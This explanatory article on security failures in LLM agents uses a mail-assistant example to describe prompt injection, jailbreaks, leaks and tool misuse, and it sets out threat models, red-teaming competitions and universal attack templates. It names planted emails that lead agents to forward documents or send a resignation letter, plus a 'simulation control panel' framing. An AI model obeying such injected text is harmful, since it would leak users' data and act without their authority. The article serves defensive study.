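# Finding and Fixing Security Failures in Deployed Language Models and Agents

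## How deployed language models fail under attack

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It represents text as tokens, which are numbered words or fragments of words, and writes one token at a time.

Companies have connected language models to mailboxes, file stores, browsers and terminals. These systems, usually called agents, work through a task in steps and act by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a file, sending mail or running code. A chatbot that fails gives someone a bad answer, but an agent may have already sent an email by the time anyone notices the failure.

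A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and outsiders write much of that material. One request shows how this creates a security problem.

### One request through a mail assistant

Suppose a finance manager uses a mail assistant, an agent that can read her inbox, search company files, open web links and send mail. She asks it to summarise her unread mail and draft replies where needed.

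Before she typed anything, the company that operates the assistant had written a system prompt, which states what the assistant is for, which rules it must follow and which tools it has. Her request comes after the system prompt. The model cannot answer from these two texts alone, so it first outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function (read the inbox) and its arguments (unread messages only). Ordinary software around the model recognises the call, stops the model's output, runs the function and pastes the result, here the full text of eleven emails, below the call. The software then runs the model again on all the text so far. The model produces another call or a final answer, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

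The format that OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss models is an example of this pasting. Each message consists of a special start token, a header that gives the message's role, the content, and a closing token. The five roles are system, developer (where OpenAI puts what most people call the system prompt), user, assistant and tool. In the documentation's weather example, a single string contains the rules, the list of tools, the question, the model's reasoning, the tool call and the returned temperature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such role markers as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse.

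OpenAI ranks the five roles for cases where instructions conflict, with system messages at the top and tool output at the bottom, so the model should always follow the manager over an email in the manager's inbox. Whether it does depends on how well training has taught it to follow the ranking, because the role markers do not enforce it.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, put this formally. Let $I_T$ stand for the trusted instructions (system prompt and user request) and $O_U$ for the untrusted observations (emails, web pages, tool results). The model receives

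$$z = \mathrm{concat}(I_T, O_U)$$

and computes each next token from $z$ as a whole. Inside the model, an attention step assigns weights that determine how strongly each position in the text draws on other positions. A marker around the email adds a few positions to this calculation. It does not force to zero the weights through which the email's tokens influence the reply. Alpay and Alpay therefore separate annotation, which asks the model to respect a boundary, from enforcement, which removes the offending text before the model runs or rejects the forbidden action afterwards.

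### Injection, jailbreaks, leaks and misused tools

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model treats as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text in. Suppose the company lets suppliers ask the mail assistant questions through a web form, and a supplier enters a line telling the assistant to drop its task and print its system prompt. If the assistant prints the prompt, the supplier has carried out a direct injection.

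Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. US government documents also call it agent hijacking. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an outsider emails a user instructions to forward the user's tax documents to the outsider. When the user asks for a summary of unread mail, the agent reads the email, follows the instructions, and forwards the documents. The outsider needs only the user's email address and never has access to the agent.

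Attackers are now sending phishing emails that target AI assistants as well as people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. One message carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden text meant to make the recipient's AI assistant summarize the message as legitimate or urgent. Senders hide such text in HTML comments, invisible styling, encoded data or zero-width characters. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so the report shows that attackers are trying this but gives little evidence of how often it works.

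A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules. The finance manager would be attempting one if she asked for a convincing phishing email and claimed it was research for a novel. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that jailbreaks and injections overlap, since injected text can be used to attempt a jailbreak. The practical difference for a defender is that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim of an indirect injection.

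Data leakage happens when private information reaches someone not entitled to it, through an attack or by accident. If the mail assistant can search company files that the employee using it can't open, an innocent question about the team's budget can bring back colleagues' salaries. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the places from which a system can leak, including the model's weights, its current input, the document store, the logs and the assistant's saved memories. A fix for one often doesn't help with another. For example, training a model to memorise less won't stop the file search from returning files the employee shouldn't see.

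Tool misuse is any tool call that the user or operator did not authorise, whatever caused it. It can happen without an attacker, as when a manager asks an assistant for a draft and the assistant sends it. OpenAI demonstrated a more serious case involving an attack, in which its testers planted an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the planted email and sent the resignation letter.

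That demonstration involved both indirect injection, which caused the failure, and tool misuse, which was the resulting harm. A defender can sometimes prevent the harm without recognising the injection. If the agent had needed confirmation to send mail, the planted email could at most have led to an odd request for approval.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained instructions to do so. The model still followed the instructions when he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day after Goodside's first examples, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, a long-standing attack on databases.

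SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program builds its query by gluing a visitor's input into a line of SQL:

`select * from users where username = '` + input + `'`

A visitor who enters `'; drop table users;` closes the quotation early. The database takes the rest as a second command and deletes the table of users. The cure is a parameterised query. The programmer writes

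`select * from users where username = ?`

and hands over the name separately. The command is now fixed, with a gap in it, and whatever fills the gap remains a value. No wording can turn it into a command. A developer can also check that every query in a program has this form, which is why the fix counts as complete for this kind of attack.

Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that an OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input as separate parameters, and that injection through the input still worked. Separate parameters do not help if text in the input can still override the instruction. Goodside tried putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, as a programmer would escape a string. Brian Mastenbrook got past that with an input containing its own quotation marks and a finished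 fake translation, followed by a new instruction. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that parameterised prompts looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

*I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), published four days after Willison named the problem, describes two difficulties that defenders still face. First, a protection that stops 99% of SQL injections would fail in practice, because attackers would keep trying until they found one it missed, and anyone who can write a sentence can try to attack a language model. Second, a new version of the model may interpret the old prompts differently, so defenders must test them again.

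In these first examples, the attacker's text came in through the application's own input. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of the indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the application will retrieve. The study used a test application built on OpenAI models, with tools much like those of the mail assistant. It could search, fetch web addresses, read and send email, look up an address book and store notes. One planted email made the application read the address book and forward the same email to the contacts in it, which makes the email a computer worm. Another injection copied itself into the stored notes and took effect again in a new session, once the user asked about the earlier conversation.

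Greshake and colleagues also attacked Bing Chat, a real product, through instructions in a web page's hidden comments. Bing ended the conversation when a user typed in a jailbreak, but similar text in the page worked. Their attacks on GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, were less effective, especially in larger programs. The test application used prepared content and the paper reports no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed.

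### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered a related problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to open the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

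According to Hardy, the compiler failed because it held authority from both the system and the user and could not specify which it was using for a given write. He rejects the obvious fix of checking for the billing file's name, because the directory held other sensitive files and more would be added. He instead proposes capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The system gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it.

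The mail assistant is a deputy in the same position, because it holds the manager's authority over her mailbox and processes requests from strangers. In a post of 8 December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) bases his argument on this similarity. He writes that a language model has no separate data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'". Detectors, training and markers all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that, while a classical confused deputy can be fixed, a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and its owner can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but can't remove the risk.

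David C advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and to put their main effort into deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of what the model writes. He favors a rule that a model processing text from some party should keep only that party's privileges. The mail assistant, for example, would lose its file search and send functions while reading a stranger's email. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the rule's own author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

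It seems hard to dispute that current models enforce no boundary inside the prompt. David C's further claim, that there is "a good chance" they never will, is a forecast. The lack of a guarantee doesn't determine how often attacks succeed. A model might ignore injected text nearly every time, and developers train models to do so. The argument also concerns only the model itself. Hardy changed which files his compiler could be made to open, rather than making it better at judging file names, and engineers can attempt something similar around a language model with designs that separate data from instructions.

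### Finding and fixing

Because they lack a complete fix for the model, developers have mostly turned to incremental security engineering, or finding and fixing. They repeatedly find failures in a running system, fix them and retest, without proving that none remain. Engineers first map the places where an attacker can put text into the system (sources) and the actions that do harm if the attacker steers them (sinks). They then search for failures by red-teaming, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission. To fix a failure, they retrain the model, add a check around it or cut back its access. They test the fix, preferably against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works. Testers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which the attack succeeds. After release, the operator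 monitors the system for failures the tests missed, and the process repeats for each new one.

OpenAI's post on Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, describes one round of this loop. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, and this automated attacker found a new class of injections. The resignation email was one of its exploits. OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and shipped the update. The post doesn't give attack success rates before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

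Government advice is similar. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to monitor their agents continuously. It also asks them to consider whether they could drop a low-value process instead of handing it to an agent. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC's later interim advice on agents includes the ability to halt one quickly.

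OpenAI and the NCSC agree on the central point. OpenAI, which sells agents, concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They disagree about what to do about it. OpenAI expects a fast enough loop to make attacks steadily harder and more costly, until people can trust an agent with their browser as they would a security-aware colleague. The NCSC expects some risk to remain and to make some uses unsuitable. Which view is closer to the truth depends on two questions that can't be answered from the mechanism alone: how well each step of the loop works, especially against attackers who adapt, and whether the same loop can secure more capable systems, when every new model may reopen failures that engineers had closed in the last one.

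## Mapping what an attacker can reach

To find and fix security failures, engineers start with a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, how they could get in and what they could do once inside. For a small agent, it can fit on a page. An engineer lists every source of outside text, every sink (a place where that text could do harm) and every store of private data, then traces each path from a source to a sink.

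The method comes from software security. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how the company applies it to ChatGPT, reasoning that an attacker needs both a source and a sink. In an ordinary program, an engineer can trace which functions receive a value. An agent has no such fixed paths, because the model can respond to any tool output with any tool call. The engineer therefore has to assume that every source reaches every sink unless ordinary code blocks the path.

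### The mail assistant's four tools

For each tool the finance manager's assistant can use, the engineer asks who can write the text the tool returns, what private data it exposes, and what harm it can do.

| Tool | Who can write to it | Private data it exposes | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Anyone who has the manager's address | Her mail, including contracts and password-reset links | None alone |
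| Search company files | Employees, and outsiders whose documents employees save | Every file the assistant's account can open | None alone |
| Open web links | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page | None, unless the browser holds her logins | Carries data out inside the address it requests; triggers actions on sites where opening a link confirms something |
| Send mail | Nobody directly, though replies land in the inbox | None | Sends data to outsiders; sends payment orders or phishing in her name |

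The column on who can write to each tool takes the most care. Even file search, which looks internal, can return an outsider's text once a clerk saves a supplier's invoice to the shared drive. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) separates authenticated sources, such as a logged-in user, from unauthenticated ones, such as web pages and external files. It records access rights in a graph $G = (S, R)$, where $S$ is the set of sources and an edge $(s_1, s_2) \in R$ means that $s_1$ may access or influence $s_2$. The agent counts as a source with its own edges. This makes the accidental leak of colleagues' salaries easy to spot in the graph, because the assistant's account has an edge to the salary folder and the manager doesn't.

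Opening a web link sends data as well as retrieving it. The request includes the full address, so an attacker who owns the server can read whatever the assistant put at the end of that address.

Three of the tools bring in text from outsiders, two hold private data and two can send something out, so there are $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ paths for stealing data. In one, a supplier's email gets the assistant to search the files for salaries and send them to the supplier in a message. In another, a web page tells the assistant to find a password-reset link in the inbox and open a URL on the attacker's server with that link appended. Another $3 \times 2 = 6$ paths need no private data. For example, an email could get the assistant to send the accounts department a payment order.

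OpenAI gives a real example of a theft path, which outside researchers reported in 2025. An email to a ChatGPT user was disguised as a follow-up on restructuring materials. It contained instructions for the assistant to take an employee's name and address from the mailbox and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, and the figure applies only to this email and this request.

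Attackers make the same inventory. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Tool Definitions* describes an attacker who finds out which tools an agent has to learn what data the agent can reach and whether it can send email.

The number of theft paths also grows faster than the number of tools. Suppose the company adds a calendar. It is a source because anyone who can send an invitation can write to it, a store because it holds private appointments, and a sink because an invitation can carry text to an outsider. The company now has four sources, three stores and three sinks, so the number of theft paths rises from 12 to 36. Users can make such additions themselves through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points to GitHub's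 official MCP server, a single tool that could read issues filed by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

A path on the map shows only that an attack is possible, because the same tool call can be legitimate or an attack. Forwarding a contract to a supplier is fine if the manager asks the assistant to do it, but it is a breach if the request comes from the supplier's email. The assistant's login is valid in both cases. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised. Siu and colleagues give four conditions for a legitimate action: the agent must pursue an objective the user authorised, each action must serve that objective, the instruction must come from an authenticated source, and information must stay within permission boundaries. Checking these conditions requires knowing which input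 caused an action, and they treat that knowledge as an ideal that working defences can only approximate.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few teams will argue through dozens of paths one at a time, and two simple rules give a quicker verdict on a design.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch the data and send it out, but the theft fails if any one is missing. Willison lists seventeen cases since April 2023 in which researchers showed such attacks on production systems, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The list is good evidence that the same flaw recurs across vendors, though it doesn't show how often criminals exploit it.

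An assistant that reads the manager's inbox already combines private data with untrusted content, so avoiding the trifecta means removing every outward channel. She would have to give up both sending and link-opening. The assistant would summarise mail and draft replies, and she would send them herself. If she removed only the send tool, data could still leak through the web addresses the assistant opens. Even its written answers could leak data, since Willison counts images that load automatically and links that a user clicks as outward channels. She could instead keep the outward channels and cut off the assistant's access to strangers' mail, web pages and suppliers' documents. The remaining option is to cut off its access to her inbox and files, but that would leave it with nothing to work on.

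Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule for Google's Chromium browser. It defines three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta allows an agent at most two of these within a session (one continuous stretch of context) until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse injections. An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions.

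Meta describes three versions of an "Email-Bot" that closely resembles the mail assistant. In the [BC] version, the bot reads mail only from trusted senders and can act freely. To follow this version, the mail assistant would also have to lose access to the open web and to any file written by an outsider. In the [AC] version, the agent can read anything else and communicate, but it has no access to the inbox or company files. It therefore can't summarise mail, although this version would suit a separate session for researching a supplier online. The [AB] version fits the manager's request best. The assistant reads all her mail and files, but it sends messages only to trusted recipients or after she has checked the draft. It would also need limits on which links it can open. For a hypothetical travel assistant, Meta suggests opening only web addresses returned by trusted sources, and none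 that the agent constructed.

Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. The mail assistant could read a supplier's website first, then permanently lose its links and its send function before it searches company files. The website's text would remain in the context and could still distort the answer, but the assistant would have no tool for sending the files' contents to the supplier.

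The two rules give different results for some designs. Suppose the company removes sending and links but adds a tool for deleting mail. The trifecta rule allows this design, since no data can leave. The Rule of Two still requires supervision, because deleting mail changes state and a stranger's email could trigger a deletion.

### What the rules miss

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed Meta's addition of state changes. He also found a gap in Meta's rule, whose diagram labeled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state "safe", although that combination can do harm without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files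 in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply closes the gap but makes the rule harder to apply. On his reading, the manager's mail account belongs under [B] even if the assistant can only send from it, because a payment order from her address could cost the company money. A team therefore has to decide which systems are sensitive before it can count properties, and the rule contains little guidance on how to do that.

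Harm is also possible without [C]. Hidden text like that in the phishing emails Barracuda described can distort an agent's summary even if the agent can only read mail. Meta's rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome, but the consequ

s might be more serious for a finance manager deciding whether to pay an invoice.

The larger difficulty is that most useful agents need all three properties. Drafting replies fits within [AB], but if the manager asks the assistant to answer routine mail while she is on a flight, it has to read strangers' messages, consult her files and send replies. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will not fit the rule, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Meta also warns that where approval is practical, a user may confirm a warning without reading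 it. It calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its current task needs. Willison nonetheless considers the rule the best practical advice available while no defence against injection is reliable.

OpenAI compares an agent that needs all three properties to a support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead some of its staff, so its software limits how much they can refund. Ordinary code could likewise limit the damage from any one mistake by an agent. For example, the mail assistant might answer routine mail unattended but be blocked from attaching files.

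### The practitioners' checklists

An engineer who maps only one system can overlook whole kinds of failure. Practitioners use shared checklists to catch them, and the best known come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications came out in August 2026. Prompt injection is first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy. The other entries are:

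- supply chain risks;
- poisoned data and models;
- unbounded consumption, such as running up the victim's computing bill;
- misinformation;
- exposure of hidden context, such as the system prompt;
- weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many document searches use;
- improper handling of the model's output.

A vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight in the order of the OWASP list, and incident data carries the rest, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post from a company that sells security testing. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection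 hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or victims failed to notice, and the count alone can't distinguish these cases. Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record.

The LLM list covers models used as components of applications. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for models that act. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Four of its entries apply directly to the mail assistant: hijacked goals, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and exploitation of human trust, where a confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action. The last is the weak point of any design that relies on the manager's approval. Three entries concern things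 the mail assistant doesn't have: messages between agents, persistent memory and code execution. The remaining three are supply chain weaknesses, cascading failures and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks are not theoretical, and they name a case for six of the ten.

MITRE ATLAS classifies attacks from the attacker's point of view, by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how), and illustrates them with case studies. EC-Council, a training and certification company, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so these totals date quickly. They also describe a new filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones. Several ATLAS entries match parts of the mail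 assistant's table. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers data that leaves through a legitimate write tool, such as email, and *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers damage that the trifecta does not.

ATLAS describes how an attack proceeds in more detail than the OWASP lists, but it covers only what adversaries do, so it leaves out accidents such as the salary leak. OWASP's entries on information disclosure, misinformation and rogue agents include failures that nobody planned. A team can use the catalogues together, because OWASP (2026) maps its LLM risks to both ATLAS and the agentic list. However, general checklists don't include details specific to one company, such as which outsiders have documents on its shared drive.

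### Which fixes come first

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. The team used the attack flow to identify chokepoints, which are the techniques that attackers rely on. An engineer can look for chokepoints in the mail assistant by counting the theft paths that pass through each part. Each sink lies on six of the twelve paths, and closing both sinks cuts all twelve. Doing the same on the input side would mean closing all three sources, including the inbox. Closing both stores would also work, but the manager needs her mail and files, so the sinks are the place to start. In the cases Willison lists, vendors also usually locked down the route by which data left.

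Counting paths gives them all equal weight, so the engineer then adjusts for how easily an attacker can start a path, how much harm it does and what the user would lose from the fix. Links probably rank first, because the manager is unlikely to notice a web request and loses little if the assistant can no longer open addresses it has composed.

The next fix is to require the manager's approval for each outgoing email. Exempting messages to colleagues would save her some clicks, but a stranger's email could then still trigger a payment order to the accounts department. After that, the company can restrict file search to files the manager herself may open. This reduces what a successful attacker can take and stops the accidental salary leak, though it doesn't close any attack path.

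Training the model to ignore injected text and filtering what it reads make attacks less likely on every path, but they don't close any path completely. OWASP tells designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, which supports limiting tools first and adding these defenses second. They may still stop most attacks in practice. OpenAI says that most of the data-theft attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses, and that a separate check on outgoing links handles the cases where the model complies. It gives no figures for either defense.

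## Searching for failures before release

A map of sources and sinks shows which attacks are possible, but someone has to attack the system to learn which ones work. Before a release, developers hire expert testers, hold public competitions, pay bounties to people who find failures, and train other models to attack the system.

### Expert testers

An expert tester can start from a single path on the map, for example the one that leads from a supplier's email through the file search to an outgoing message. He plants an email in a copy of the finance manager's mailbox, asks the assistant for the summary she would ask for, and reads every tool call that follows. If the assistant searched the files but sent nothing, the first half of the attack worked, so he rewrites only the second. This kind of testing can find failures that depend on the details of one product, such as an approval screen that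 cuts off a long list of recipients.

Red-teaming by human experts is slow and can miss attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), human exercises take so long to design and run that they limit how quickly the company can find new failures, and they yield too few attacks to train a model on. OpenAI's automated attacker for its Atlas browser also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

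Skilled testers are also getting harder to find. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, interviewed Matt Fredrikson, who heads Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, clever testers could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded chatbots within about a day, and the top performer on its platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the tester has to set up an environment and get text into it. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this.

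### Two competitions on agents

A competition lets hundreds or thousands of people search for failures, instead of a few experts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran on Gray Swan's Arena platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The organisers built agents on 22 models from eight developers and hid the models' names. They wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a particular violation for contestants to cause. In one, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14, and contestants tried to make it buy a gun. An automated judge scored each entry quickly, and contestants could appeal to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute.

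Nearly 2,000 contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 violations, or roughly 3.4% of attempts. They caused every type of violation in every model. Measured per user session, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The comparison was not controlled, because contestants chose their own methods, but the gap is concerning for mail assistants, which routinely read text written by outsiders.

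Zou and colleagues also selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one query per scenario, and the rate approached 100% for most models with ten queries. A tester who tries each attack idea once will therefore miss many failures.

The second competition, which ran in late 2025, covered only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026) tested 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-calling agents, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. One scenario closely resembles the running example. A user asks a mail assistant to check for urgent messages, and the contestant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. To win, the contestant must get the assistant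 to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

An attack also had to leave no sign of the injection or the harmful action in the agent's final answer. Dziemian and colleagues added this condition because users tend to read only the final answer, and an agent's log of tool calls is usually too long to inspect. Ordinary code checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack passed only if it scored above 7 on all of them. Seven scenarios used only the code check, so attacks there did not have to stay hidden.

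Because of the second condition, the competition's success rates leave out many attempts in which the agent did the damage but the user could have noticed afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the concealment check, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the harmful actions passed. A company worried about payment orders would want to count those attempts too, since the money may be gone by the time the manager reads the answer.

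Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the contest closed, so contestants had not run out of working attacks. However, some of the growth came from reusing attacks. For two models, successes jumped when someone discovered a template that worked in many scenarios.

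The competitions spent little prize money per successful attack. The first paid out $171,800, or less than $3 per violation, and the later one had a pool of $40,000, or less than $5 per success. These figures exclude the cost of running the models and the platform. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes another benefit of competitions: contestants keep inventing new attacks, while a fixed test set reveals little about the many models that now resist well-known ones.

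The figures are less informative about finished products. In the second competition, contestants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, advantages real attackers seldom have. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off filters. On the other hand, an attack had only one turn in which to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. They also found that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

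Other contests tested attacks against systems with defences. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) presents data from a public challenge in which contestants adapted their attacks to a defended mail assistant. In one account in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025), a defence caught imitation role markers, so the contestants tried hiding them in HTML, switching languages and adding random characters. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest that the bounty company HackerOne ran with the training platform Hack The Box. Of 217 active players, about 98% solved the introductory task, which had a simple guardrail, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

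Static results go out of date quickly, so Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, announced quarterly updates through new competitions. There are signs that the work has continued, but not that the updates are quarterly. *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (thespacelab.tv, 2026) describes a comparison that used a Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan opened a larger indirect injection contest with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn's report on the contest dates from the opening day, so it contains no results.

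### Attacks that work on many models

Most successful attacks exploit the details of one scenario. A universal attack works across several scenarios and models with only a few words changed. To find such attacks, Dziemian and colleagues converted every successful attack into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They linked two attacks with vectors $u$ and $v$ when their cosine similarity,

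$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

exceeded 0.8. Attacks connected by such links formed a cluster, and the team kept clusters that covered at least three scenarios.

Five clusters remained. The largest contained 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. One contestant wrote all 63, each time telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel so that it would treat the planted text as commands from the system. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions, since these attacks worked on models from several companies.

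A contest that the cloud company Lambda ran with the University of California, Berkeley gave a similar result. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* compares 1,433 winning attacks and finds that many did not depend on the agent's job. The trick that got an expenses agent to accept a fake executive approval also made a supply agent order fifty times too much. Testing with general tricks alone is still not enough, because in the late-2025 competition the techniques that worked best against coding agents were mostly different from those that worked best against other agents.

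Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 of these that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry among earlier models in their competition.

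Part of the explanation is selection, since a robust model filters out crude attacks that would succeed against a weak one. Dziemian and colleagues also think that crude attacks rely on simple tricks that safety training has taught robust models to ignore, while the attacks that still work exploit something more basic in how all these models follow instructions. The data fit this account but do not prove it. Only 44 attacks came from Opus 4.5, and contestants could reuse a trick that had worked on one model against another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

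Even so, a rate of 44% to 81% is close to complete transfer, because attacks often failed when the team repeated them on the model they had first broken. On the Claude and GPT models, only about half or more worked again. A company that builds its mail assistant on a cheap model should therefore test it with attacks that broke stronger ones. Attacks collected on the cheap model would reveal little about a stronger model if the company later upgraded. The asymmetry also made some attacks safer to share. Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model, and privately gave developers the attacks on their own models.

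### Bounties before launch

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid failure they report. Companies usually run bounties on released products, where anyone can look for bugs. A bounty before launch gives outsiders access to a system with unfixed weaknesses, so the company has to choose whom to let in.

The competition that Zou and colleagues describe served partly as such a bounty. Several of its 22 models were unreleased at the time, and some of the prize money went to the first person to break a model. According to Kahn, Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted testers sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no guardrails.

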